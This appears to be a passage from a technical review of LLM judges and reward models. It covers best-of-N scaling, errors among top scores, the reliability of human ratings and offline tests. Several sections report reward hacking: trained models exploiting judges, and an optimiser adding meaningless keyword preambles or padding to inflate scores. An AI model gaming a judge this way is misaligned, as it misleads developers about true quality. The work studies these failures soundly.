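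That detail is expensive. If two judges differ only in the top share δ of their scores, and quality runs from 0 to 1, their best-of-N results can differ by at most

1 − (1 − δ)^N,

which is roughly Nδ while that number is small. A fault in the top 1% can cost at most four points of quality at N = 4, and it becomes serious only as N approaches 100. A developer who tested the faulty judge with 16 candidates would find an average quality of 0.79, against 0.49 for a random choice, and might reasonably conclude that more candidates would help further.

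A researcher with *K* labelled answers to a prompt can at least work out best-of-N for every N up to *K*, without drawing new samples. After sorting the answers from lowest to highest score, the chance that answer *j* wins among N drawn at random is

C(*j* − 1, N − 1) / C(*K*, N),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Multiplying each answer's label by its chance of winning and adding the results gives the expected quality. Gui and colleagues prove that no such calculation can rule out a decline beyond *K*, because a fault can always sit in a slice too thin for *K* answers to reveal.

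### Why the highest scores attract errors

The worthless 1% was an assumption, but ordinary errors might produce something similar. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus a random error. A very high score can then come from a very good answer or from a mediocre one with a large error in its favour. Which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

In a simple case, half the answers are right, with a quality of 1, and half are wrong, with a quality of 0. A score of 6 comes from either a right answer with an error of 5 or a wrong answer with an error of 6. The table gives the odds that the answer is right for three kinds of error, each with a scale of 1.

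| Score | Bell-curve errors | Laplace errors | Student's *t* errors (3 degrees of freedom) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 12 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |
| 6 | 245 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 20 | about 300 million to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

If the judge's errors follow a bell curve, an error of 6 is so much rarer than an error of 5 that a high score is nearly conclusive evidence that the answer is right. Laplace errors become rarer by the same factor with each extra point, so beyond a certain level a higher score adds no further evidence. Student's *t* distribution has heavy tails, so extreme errors are far more common than under a bell curve. An error of 20 is then almost as likely as an error of 19, and an extremely high score is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

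Gui and colleagues turn this into a theorem for qualities that lie within fixed limits and errors that don't depend on quality. As N grows, best-of-N has three possible fates:

- With bell-curve errors, quality keeps rising towards the best possible, though each further gain takes many more candidates.
- With Laplace errors, it rises to a plateau below the best possible.
- With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the average of a random answer, so any gain at small N disappears.

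In the simple case above, with Student's *t* errors, the calculated best number of candidates is 11. Making the errors three times as large does not change that number, although it lowers the gain.

A correlation can't distinguish these cases because it mostly reflects ordinary errors on ordinary answers. In simulations with very heavy tails, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak in quality from 12 candidates to 32, but quality still fell after that. Even if a judge has bell-curve errors on all but one answer in 10,000 and heavy-tailed errors on the rest, the quality of best-of-N picks will eventually fall back to the average as N grows, though nobody would notice with a few dozen candidates.

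These theorems fit a reward model, whose scores have no upper limit, better than an LLM judge that marks from 1 to 10. The identity still holds on a bounded scale if we assign tied answers the average quality of their group. Suppose 5% of answers get a 10. A set of 60 candidates will almost always include at least one of them, and the system will choose at random among the answers scored 10. Drawing more candidates then leaves quality at the average for that group. If answers scored 9 are better than answers scored 10, quality will first rise above that average and then fall to it. With such a judge, the accuracy of best-of-N therefore approaches the score-conditional accuracy of the top score as N grows.

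### When wrong answers' scores vary more

The bell-curve result is reassuring only if the judge's errors are equally large for good and bad answers. When Gui and colleagues let the size of the errors depend on quality, the conclusion reverses. As N grows, the chosen answer's quality approaches the level at which the errors are largest, so if the judge is least consistent about the worst answers, best-of-N eventually chooses the worst answers. This happens because the probability of a very large bell-curve error depends much more on the spread of the errors than on their average. In one simulated case, the judge ordered 83% of pairs correctly, but the quality of the chosen answer still declined within 512 candidates.

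Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reach the same result by treating selection as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Let right answers' scores follow a bell curve with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers' scores one with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The highest of N draws from a bell curve is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln N). If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the wrong answers' maximum starts lower and grows faster. The two are equal when

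N* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

For example, suppose a judge scores right answers 1.5 points higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. The crossover comes at about 90 candidates. For a second judge that differs only in having a standard deviation of 1.3 for wrong answers, it comes at about 270,000, more candidates than anyone would use. Yet a test on pairs of right and wrong answers would barely distinguish the two judges, because the right answer scores higher in 80% of pairs with the first judge and 82% with the second.

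Accuracy starts to fall before the crossover, so the crossover only roughly marks where the decline begins. In the first case, if half of all answers are right and the wrong ones have an average score of 0, the chance that an answer is right peaks at 79% at a score of 2.7, then falls to 46% at 5 and 15% at 6.

The analysis also explains why a judge's accuracy on pairs is a poor guide to its accuracy at large N. A test on pairs measures whether a right answer usually outscores a wrong one, and if it does, going from one candidate to two helps. As N grows, whether accuracy eventually rises or falls depends on whether right or wrong answers reach the higher scores. Accuracy can therefore rise and then fall if right answers usually win in pairs but wrong answers reach the highest scores. In the opposite case, it can fall at first and recover later.

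Yano and colleagues had six reward models score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a model that answered it. Right answers had the higher average score, but wrong answers often had the larger variance. This suggests that wrong answers may get some of the highest scores, but it doesn't prove it, because the larger variance may come from wrong answers with very low scores. A direct check would compare how many right and wrong answers appear among the highest scores. The method also needs answers that are clearly right or wrong, so it doesn't carry over directly to essays or advice.

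### The same weighting in training

Training on a judge's scores similarly emphasises the top of the range. The usual objective rewards a model for high scores and penalises it for moving away from its original behaviour, with β setting the strength of the penalty. The model that best meets this objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(score/β), so a smaller β gives the highest-scoring answers more weight relative to the rest.

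Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, derive what a mistaken judge does to this solution. Their theorem assumes that the true quality of the original model's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that the judge's score is some function *f* of true quality, and that the scores are also spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average true quality after training is then

∫₀¹ *f*⁻¹(*u*) e^(*u*/β) d*u* / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)],

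where *f*⁻¹(*u*) is the true quality of an answer with score *u*. The theorem also shows that the distance the model moves from its original behaviour depends only on β and not on *f*. Two judges can therefore be compared at the same distance.

This formula has the same form as the best-of-N identity, with e^(*u*/β) in place of N*u*^(N − 1). When β is 0.1, the top tenth of scores gets 63% of the weight and the bottom half gets less than 1%. Suppose the judge gives its top 1% of scores to the worst 1% of answers and orders the rest correctly, so that its correlation is again 0.94. The average quality is then 0.58 at β = 1, 0.81 at β = 0.1 and 0.37 at β = 0.01, compared with 0.58, 0.90 and 0.99 for a perfect judge.

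The assumption that quality is evenly spread is fairly harmless, because it amounts to measuring quality by rank. The assumption that the score is a function of quality is stronger, because it means that two equally good answers always get the same score, which rules out random errors and any bias towards length. The formula still holds without this second assumption, for a judge with errors of any kind, if we replace *f*⁻¹(*u*) with *Q*(*u*), the average quality of answers with score *u*.

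Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among the highest scores, and that ranking the best answers correctly is enough. In their calculations, a judge that correctly ranked only the top 10% of answers came close to the ideal result once training had moved the model a moderate distance from its starting point.

However, the harm from an error at the top depends on which answers are there. A judge that only reverses the order of the best 10% would, in the limit, lead the model to answers of quality 0.90, because that whole group is good. The severe losses occur when bad answers receive the highest scores. The theorem also describes the ideal end point of training, which only changes how often the model gives answers it could already produce.

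### Where length and formatting come in

Length and formatting could cause errors at the top of the score range, because many judges reward them and a poor answer can be long and heavily formatted. They also matter more when the answers are similar in quality, because they then account for a larger share of the differences in score. A restricted range lowers a correlation for the same reason.

Suppose a judge's score is the sum of an answer's quality, a bonus for length and a random error, which are unrelated to one another and have standard deviations of 1, 0.3 and 0.2 across all answers. The score correlates at 0.94 with quality and 0.28 with length. Now take a group of competent answers whose quality has a standard deviation of 0.2, but whose lengths vary as much as before. Within that group, the score correlates at 0.49 with quality and 0.73 with length. The length bias is no larger,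 but it now affects the ranking more than quality does.

Applying this to real judges is an inference, because none of the perturbation results described earlier compares the size of a bias among strong answers with its size among weak ones. But Girrbach and colleagues found that judges' scores cluster near the top of the scale, so even a small bonus for headings or extra words could change which answer comes first.

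If lengths follow the same bell curve for good and bad answers, a bonus of this kind behaves like any other bell-curve error, and adding candidates still improves best-of-N results, but more slowly. For results to decline, there must be another factor, such as bad answers that vary more in length than good ones, or a few answers with a feature that earns an extreme bonus.

Some metrics correlate well with human ratings but can still be exploited. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) reports that LLM judges had the strongest correlations with human ratings among the ordinary baseline metrics, but did badly when the researchers manipulated the texts, such as by padding or rephrasing them. Constant answers that ignored the question reached the top of some automatic benchmarks whose rankings had correlated well with human preferences.

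The evidence is mixed on what the highest-scoring wrong answers look like. Gui and colleagues found that wrong programs with top scores were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more often had explanatory text around the code. In the one clear failure on mathematics problems, however, the top-scoring answers were shorter than the rest. Both findings are associations, so neither shows that length caused the scores.

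## Whether human ratings or ground truth should be the standard

A long wrong answer that gets a judge's top score may impress human raters too, so comparing the judge with human ratings can miss some errors among its top scores that known answers would reveal. The choice of reference label can also change which judge looks best. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, ranked far higher against expert preferences than against known answers.

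### Opinions and facts

One argument for using human ratings is that many qualities have no objective check, such as whether an explanation is clear or an apology is tactful. Human ratings are also sometimes the outcome a developer wants to predict, as when a company wants to know whether customers will like an assistant's replies. Wei and Jia apply this view to translation and define a system's true quality as its average score over infinitely many human judgments, which makes people right on average by definition.

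Human ratings are hard to accept as the standard for questions with a right answer. Suppose half of 100 answers are correct, and the raters pass all 50 plus 20 wrong answers that sound convincing. A judge that makes the same mistakes agrees with the raters on every answer, while a judge that makes no mistakes agrees with them on only 80. Hiring more raters won't help if they find the same 20 answers convincing.

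Raters also get tired or careless. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research showing that data from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, got worse over time despite attention checks and screening. Carelessness is easier to deal with than a shared weakness for convincing prose, because the random errors it causes average out.

### How noise limits the correlation

Suppose each rating is the sum of what people on average would give the answer and a random error. The reliability of the ratings, *R*, is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between answers. It is also the correlation we would expect between two raters. If *r*_true is the judge's correlation with the error-free averages, its expected correlation with the actual ratings is

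*r*_observed = *r*_true × √*R*.

Statisticians call this the attenuation formula. (A fuller version separates out random errors in the judge's scores in the same way.) If two raters correlate at 0.5, even a judge that predicts the error-free averages perfectly will correlate at only √0.5 = 0.71 with a single rater. Averaging *m* raters increases the reliability to *mR*/[1 + (*m* − 1)*R*], which raises the limit:

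| Correlation between two raters | Limit with one rater | Average of three | Average of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Each limit in the first column is higher than the correlation between two raters. A good judge can therefore agree with a person better than another person does, because comparing two people involves two sets of random errors instead of one. This may be enough to explain why the judge in *EuroExec* matched one expert's ordering of answers more closely than a second expert did.

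*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) provides figures that can test the formula. The model Mistral Large scored the relevance of the SummEval summaries, which three experts had also rated. Its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.42 with one expert's ratings, 0.54 with the median of all three experts' ratings and 0.61 with their mean. The experts' reliability was about 0.40, so the formula predicts a rise from 0.42 to 0.54. The correlation with the mean may be higher than predicted because the mean creates fewer ties.

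Researchers can also use the formula in reverse. If the observed correlation is 0.60 and the reliability is 0.5, the estimated correlation with the error-free averages is 0.60/√0.5 ≈ 0.85. But the formula corrects only for noise, not for bias that raters share, because it counts everything they agree on as a real difference between answers. If they all prefer long answers, that preference makes their ratings more reliable, and a judge that also favors long answers gets a higher corrected correlation.

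### Where the raters disagree

Noise can also make a judge look as good as a person when it isn't. Elangovan and colleagues show this with MNLI, a data set in which five people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The judge was Claude 3 Sonnet, and the figures are Krippendorff's alpha.

| Items | Share of items | Between people | Judge and human majority |
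| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Over all items, the judge seems to agree with people about as often as they agree with each other. It agrees with them less often than that on items where everyone agreed, but the disputed items offset this because human agreement there is low and easy to match. If two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, a coin toss agrees with each of them half the time, although they never agree with each other.

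The comparison on unanimous items overstates the gap between the judge and people, though, because selecting those items guarantees that people score 100%. A sixth person would not have agreed with the other five every time. The published figures allow a fairer comparison: when any four of the raters agreed, the fifth agreed with them about 92% of the time and the judge about 88%. On clear items, the judge was therefore about four points worse than a person, rather than the eleven points implied by comparing 89% with 100%.

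Elangovan and colleagues recommend grouping items by how much the raters agreed and reporting results for each group. This takes little extra work when each item already has several ratings, but many data sets have only one rating per item, so researchers can't tell the clear items from the disputed ones.

### When two labels are both reasonable

Some disagreement isn't error, because a single rater may think two labels are both reasonable, for example when the instructions don't define "toxic" precisely. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, and argue that forcing raters to choose one label can make the wrong judge look best.

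Suppose 100 people read a comment. Thirty consider it toxic, 30 consider it harmless, and 40 think either label is reasonable. If those 40 have to choose and all pick "not toxic", that label wins 70 to 30. A judge that also rates the comment borderline, but labels borderline comments "toxic", then counts as wrong, while a judge that rates it harmless counts as right. Yet 70 of the 100 people would accept the label "toxic", so a moderator who removes any comment that most people would accept as toxic should prefer the first judge.

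The votes alone don't reveal this. If a share *p* of raters choose "toxic", and a share β of the others would also have accepted it, the share who find the label reasonable is

*p* + β(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.3, that could be anything from 30% to 100%. In the example β is 40/70, which gives 70%.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. They found that choosing a judge by its agreement with forced choices could yield one that performed up to 31% worse than the judge their own method selected. In a toxicity task from an earlier version of the study, which tested eight judges, Mistral Small came closest to people's decisions about what to filter but ranked seventh by agreement with forced choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by agreement with forced choices but was 30% less consistent with people's filtering decisions than Mistral Small.

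These percentages depend on assumed values of β for the human raters, because nobody asked them which labels they found reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of values based on those they had measured in the judges. The judges' values varied widely, from 0.10 to 0.53 for the fluency of summaries, so judges clearly resolve doubtful cases differently. It is still unknown how often this leads developers to choose the wrong judge.

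A borderline comment has no objectively correct label, so the remedy is to collect better human ratings. Researchers can add a "maybe" option and define when to use it, or ask raters to tick every label they consider reasonable. For existing data, Guerdan and colleagues suggest estimating β by collecting both kinds of rating on a small sample. In their simulations, 100 such items worked almost as well as having the fuller ratings for every item.

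### What a correlation with people can prove

Chehbouni and colleagues make a more basic objection, drawn from measurement theory, the social-science framework for testing measures of abstract concepts. Researchers usually defend LLM judges by appealing to convergent validity, meaning that the judge's scores correlate with an established measure of the same thing. This only works if the established measure is itself valid, which means that it captures the concept it is meant to capture. Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that human ratings of text are valid, citing a review that found vague instructions and inconsistent or missing definitions of the criteria across twenty years of studies.

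Measurement theory has other tests, and a judge can fail either of the following even if its scores correlate well with ratings. Discriminant validity requires that a score not reflect qualities it isn't meant to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that judges confuse fluency with relevance, and that safety judges may classify an unsafe prompt as harmless if it contains an apology. Predictive validity requires that scores predict something outside the test, such as whether users solve their problem.

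The article argues a position and does not review the literature exhaustively, so it doesn't show that judges' scores are generally invalid, but it does show why a correlation of 0.8 with poorly defined ratings shouldn't persuade anyone that they are valid. Its argument also applies to ground truth. Checking a final answer against a key is highly reliable, but it may not be a valid measure of good reasoning.

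A correct final answer often doesn't mean the reasoning was sound. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. If the reference label depends only on the final answer, a judge that marks the solution down for its method will be counted as wrong. Guessing also produces correct answers. If a model properly solves 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, it will on average get another 15% of the set right by luck, so more than a quarter of its correct answers will have no sound reasoning behind them.

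Objective checks also cover few of the tasks people give to language models, and only part of the quality of an answer. A program can pass every test and still be hard to maintain. A developer who validates a judge only on mathematics and code has to assume that it will do as well on essays and advice. That is doubtful, because a judge can sometimes grade a mathematics answer by solving the problem and comparing results, which doesn't work for tasks with no single correct answer, such as writing a condolence letter.

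### What happened when the standard changed

Machine translation provided an early example of how much the choice of human raters matters. WMT, the translation conference, had ranked its 2020 systems using scores out of 100 from crowd workers, researchers and translators. For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues instead had professional translators mark every error they found, up to five per segment. A major error usually carried a penalty of 5 points, a minor one 1 and a completely garbled segment 25.

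For Chinese to English, the new ranking correlated negatively with the old one. One human translation rose from ninth place to second, and one machine system fell from second to ninth. The ranking of automatic metrics also changed completely. For English to German, the average Pearson correlation between metrics and human ratings rose from 0.54 to 0.88, so the earlier correlation was mediocre largely because the human ratings were poor. Most metrics agreed with the translators more closely than WMT's own human ratings did.

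Freitag and colleagues changed both the raters and the method, but they also had crowd workers and professionals score the same translations on a single scale from 0 to 6. The professionals' scores ranked the systems almost the same way as error marking did, while the crowd workers' scores for Chinese to English ranked a machine system above both human translations. Expertise therefore seems to have mattered more than error marking for ranking systems. On single segments, the Kendall's τ between the professionals' scores and the error marks was only about 0.5, so even expert ratings of one answer are quite noisy.

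Expert *preferences* may still be a poor guide to other qualities, such as harmlessness. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons in which more than 700 clinicians chose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to 2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. They tended to prefer longer answers, and the most preferred model failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up.

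Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is negatively associated with safety across models, with a correlation of −0.61, but their published figures don't support this. Across the 12 models they list, the correlation between preference strength and harmlessness failures is about −0.06, which is effectively zero. The models also answered different cases, and some had more of the difficult ones, so comparisons between models are weak evidence for or against an association.

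The stronger evidence comes from 5,168 comparisons in which the same clinician scored both answers:

| Preferred answer's score | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher than the other's | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| The same | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Lower | 4.0% | 2.1% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that in 46% of comparisons the preferred answer was no safer than the other, but in nearly all of those the two answers tied on safety. When clinicians rated one answer as less harmful, they preferred it 93% of the time, and when they rated one as more accurate, they preferred it 97% of the time. Some of this may be a halo effect, in which clinicians gave higher scores to whichever answer they liked. Even so, the results suggest that preference rarely conflicts with the safety differences clinicians notice. The main problem is that many votes contain no information about safety, so a judge's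 accuracy on those votes measures only how well it predicts clinicians' other preferences.

The clinicians' choices partly reflect presentation. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted them slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did, with a pseudo-*R*² (a measure of fit) of 0.59 against 0.55. Elhassan and colleagues call these surface features, but completeness seems to be more than that, since leaving out a warning sign can harm a patient. The study also has no ground truth. Its accuracy scores are clinicians' opinions, and clinicians agreed with each other less on accuracy than on most other criteria.

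### Which standard to trust at the top of the range

Raters have the most trouble telling answers apart when they are all good, for the same reason that judges do. Suppose quality again follows a bell curve, and the raters' reliability is 0.5 across all answers. If their errors stay the same size, reliability within the best tenth drops to 0.14, and even a perfect judge would correlate at only 0.38 with a single rater. A researcher would need to average six raters' scores per answer to bring the reliability back to 0.5.

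The errors may not stay the same size. Elangovan and colleagues found that raters were more consistent about summaries with a median rating of 1 or 5 than about those in between. This is partly because at least two of three raters must choose 5 to give a median of 5, whereas ratings of 2, 3 and 4 give a median of 3 even though only one rater chose it. Agreeing that several summaries deserve a 5 also doesn't help to decide which is best, and about a quarter of the summaries in their data had a median coherence rating of 5.

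The translation study shows how a weak standard can hide errors about the best items. For English to German, the metrics' average Kendall's τ against the professionals' error marks was 0.64 for machine systems alone, but 0.12 when two human translations were included. The professionals had rated those translations above every machine system, and the metrics' scores did not reflect this, perhaps because many metrics reward similarity to a reference translation. Against WMT's original ratings, adding the human translations lowered the average τ only from 0.44 to 0.39. These averages cover only seven to nine systems, but the same contrast appeared for Chinese to English.

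Comparing answers with ground truth doesn't become noisier as the answers improve. Where ground truth exists, it is better than human ratings for finding out whether the judge gives its highest scores to wrong answers. But it usually can't rank two correct answers, so deciding which is clearer or more useful still requires human ratings, preferably from several experts.

It is uncertain whether experts can be trusted at the top of the score range on tasks with no objective check. One test would be to have them rate answers that can be checked. Tan and colleagues' pairs lack the human ratings this requires, and the clinical comparisons lack the known answers. A better study would take a few hundred of the answers that a judge scores highest, rewrite them to a similar length and layout, and confirm that the rewriting had not changed their content. Several experts would then rate each one without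 seeing the answer key, the judge's score or the name of the model.

If the experts rated wrong answers clearly lower than right ones, researchers could reasonably rely on similar ratings where answers can't be checked. Otherwise, a judge's agreement with experts would be weak evidence about its highest scores. If the experts also rated the original versions, researchers could see how much length and formatting had influenced the ratings, which matters because people's reactions to features such as markdown are hard to predict. The experts should also examine the reasoning behind the correct answers to find out how many were right by luck.

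The choice of task also matters, because experts who can spot a wrong answer in mathematics may be worse at spotting bad advice. Medical cases in which later tests confirmed the diagnosis would be a good choice, because answers to them include explanation and advice as well as a checkable diagnosis.

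## Whether tests on fixed answers predict what happens when a judge is optimised against

The tests described so far mostly use answers that existed before the judge was used for selection or training. Selection favours the answers the judge scores highest, and training also changes what the model writes. Researchers disagree about how well tests on fixed answers, often called offline tests, can predict the results of either.

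The evidence is mixed. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), the benchmark scores of 113 reward models strongly predicted the same models' performance in best-of-N selection. However, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* trained language models on the scores of judges that reason before they answer, and found a weakness that earlier studies of reasoning judges on fixed answers had not revealed. Given enough training, the small model Llama-3.1-8B found patterns that exploited much stronger judges, such as gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

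### Failures in selection were rare

Gui and colleagues, whose theory explains how choosing from more candidates can lead to a worse answer, also checked how often this happens. They used public data with 32 answers to each prompt, written by four language models. The five tasks covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, instruction following and short Python programs. Thirteen reward models scored the answers, giving 65 combinations of task and reward model. For each combination, the researchers compared the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring answers to each prompt with the share among all 32.

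The top four were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations, all of them in Python programming. As a check, Gui and colleagues added a crude scoring rule that rewards verbosity. It failed on all five tasks, so the method can find failures when they exist. These are the six reward models that failed on Python, with differences in percentage points:

| Reward model | Pairs ordered correctly | Top four minus average | Best N | Loss from best N to N = 32 |
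| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

These six reward models were poor overall, not only at the top of the score range. The best ordered 53.7% of pairs correctly, and four did worse than chance. A developer who had run an ordinary accuracy test on Python programs would have rejected all six.

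Gui and colleagues then tested whether a developer could use the top-four comparison to decide when to limit N. For each combination, they split the prompts into two halves. If the top four were worse than average in one half, they chose the best N from that half and tried it on the other. Otherwise they kept N at 32. They used each half in turn to set the limit, which made 130 trials, and the limit clearly helped in nine.

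If we pick one of those nine trials and one of the other 121 at random, the top-four comparison gives the stronger warning for the trial from the nine 98.3% of the time. Plain ranking accuracy does so 97.2% of the time, and the difference could easily be due to chance. In the six failing combinations, limiting N raised the share of correct choices by 9.2 percentage points on average.

These results are serious evidence against assuming that errors among the top-scored answers are common. They include no case like the invented judge with a high correlation and worthless top answers. A second experiment tested four reward models on competition and school mathematics, with 256 answers per problem. When the reward models saw both question and answer, none of the eight combinations of reward model and type of mathematics showed a statistically clear decline as N grew.

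The one clear failure in mathematics came when the reward model Tulu-3 8B scored answers without the questions. Accuracy peaked at four candidates and was six points lower at 256. When the researchers kept the usual layout but replaced each question with "[Question omitted]", the decline almost disappeared. The change of layout may therefore have caused more of the decline than the missing question did.

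The main experiment drew 32 candidates per prompt, so it can't reveal a fault that matters only when a system draws hundreds. The evidence also covers only tasks with checkable answers, and the scorers were trained reward models rather than prompted LLM judges, which produce many more ties among their highest scores.

The results also depended on which model wrote the answers. Eurus's top four beat the average by 13.0 points when Llama 3 8B wrote the Python programs, but fell 12.7 points short of it when Claude 3 Haiku wrote them. The other five reward models in the table also did better than average on programs from some models and worse on programs from others. An offline test on one model's answers can therefore give the wrong sign for another's, and training changes the model that writes the answers.

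### Answers too rare for a test set

In principle, a researcher could still predict the result of training from a large enough sample of the original model's answers. The researcher could label the answers and weight each one as training would, using the exponential factor described earlier.

A fixed test set can miss the answers that training makes common, because they may be extremely rare at the start. Suppose the judge badly overrates a style that the original model uses once in 100,000 answers, and training leads the model to use it in half its answers. A test set of 1,000 answers from the original model has only a 1% chance of containing an example.

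An optimiser can also find such a style without changing the model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote another model's prompt to raise a judge's score. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, so the program raised the score by making the model open every explanation with a fixed, meaningless preamble full of them.

### Why an accurate judge can be a poor training signal

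A judge that orders answers perfectly is always the best choice for best-of-N, but it can still train a model very slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why. The usual training methods make an answer more likely if it scores above the model's current average, and the size of the increase depends on how far above average it scores. If all the answers the model is likely to give score between 7.00 and 7.01, each training step barely changes the model, even if the judge orders them perfectly.

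Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores of a model's own answers to one prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between two such answers:

Var(*r*) = ½ E[(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′))²].

They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to Var(*r*)^(−1/3), where the variance is averaged over the training prompts. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower bound rises tenfold. Rank correlation can't detect low variance because it ignores the size of the gaps between scores.

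The experiments used the language model Pythia-2.8B and a strong reward model that stood in for ground truth. The researchers trained five further reward models, varying how much of their training data consisted of Pythia's own answers. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the ground-truth scores without changing their order. The table also shows accuracy on a fixed collection of answers from other sources.

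| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, Pythia's answers | Accuracy, fixed collection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model that ranked answers perfectly but scored them close together improved Pythia's true quality more slowly than less accurate ones did. For about the first two passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the ground truth. Across the six reward models, the gain in true quality after one pass correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own answers and −0.51 with accuracy on the fixed collection.

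The artificial sixth model contributes a lot to the negative figures. Variance and accuracy on Pythia's answers rank the five ordinary reward models in exactly the same order, so the data can't show which of the two mattered. But accuracy on the fixed collection ranks those five in nearly the reverse order. Reward models that did well on the fixed collection and badly on Pythia's answers were poor training signals and tended to cause over-optimisation.

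High variance speeds up training, but in longer runs with imperfect reward models, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Razin and colleagues also trained several language models with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed between language models. *RewardBench 2* reports that success in training also depended on whether the reward model and the trained model came from the same family.

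### Weighting errors by the harm they do

If plain accuracy predicts training results poorly, one reason may be that it counts every misordered pair equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) shows that some errors hardly matter. Suppose a judge gives the model's answers to a prompt an average score of 6, but gives one good answer 4 and one bad answer 5. The judge ranks these two answers wrongly, but both scores are below the average, so training won't make the bad answer more common. Errors on answers that the model almost never gives are usually harmless too, unless training makes those answers more likely.

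An error in the reward can even help training. In one simulation, the best answer had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1, and the mediocre answer was much more likely at the start. Trained on the true rewards, the model first learned to give the mediocre answer almost always, and kept doing so for a long time. With the mediocre answer wrongly scored −1, the model moved straight to the best one.

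Shang and colleagues turned this into a measure they call harm-aware accuracy. Each test item has a preferred answer *y*⁺ and several worse answers, and *V* is the average score of the model's own answers to that prompt. The judge gets credit for the item if

highest score among the worse answers < max{*r*(*y*⁺), *V*}.

Ordinary accuracy leaves out *V*. Calculating *V* takes some extra work because the researcher has to sample answers from the model that is about to be trained.

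The researchers trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and compared the gains in quality with each reward model's accuracy, measured beforehand. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but its Spearman correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be statistically distinguishable from zero. Giving less weight to improbable answers did not consistently help.

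These results are weak given how favourable the test conditions were. The researchers measured accuracy on the same prompts they used for training, and the same reward model supplied both the reference labels and the final measure of quality. A developer who picks a judge by offline accuracy before a long training run is relying on a link that is hard to detect even under these conditions.

### Better rubrics for strong answers

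The rubric experiments by Zhang and colleagues are more encouraging for offline tests. Each rubric is a weighted checklist written for one prompt. GPT-4.1-mini checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. GPT-4.1 wrote the first version of each rubric from the prompt alone. To refine it, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 two answers and asked for criteria that would tell them apart. In one medical example, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion that the answer must call for urgent imaging.

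The researchers compared rubrics refined on "good" answers, from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with rubrics refined on "great" ones, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most refined version used a mix of strong models. They measured how well each rubric matched GPT-4.1's preferences between two strong answers and between two weak ones. The win rates are for a trained Qwen3-8B-Base model against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version that can reason at length.

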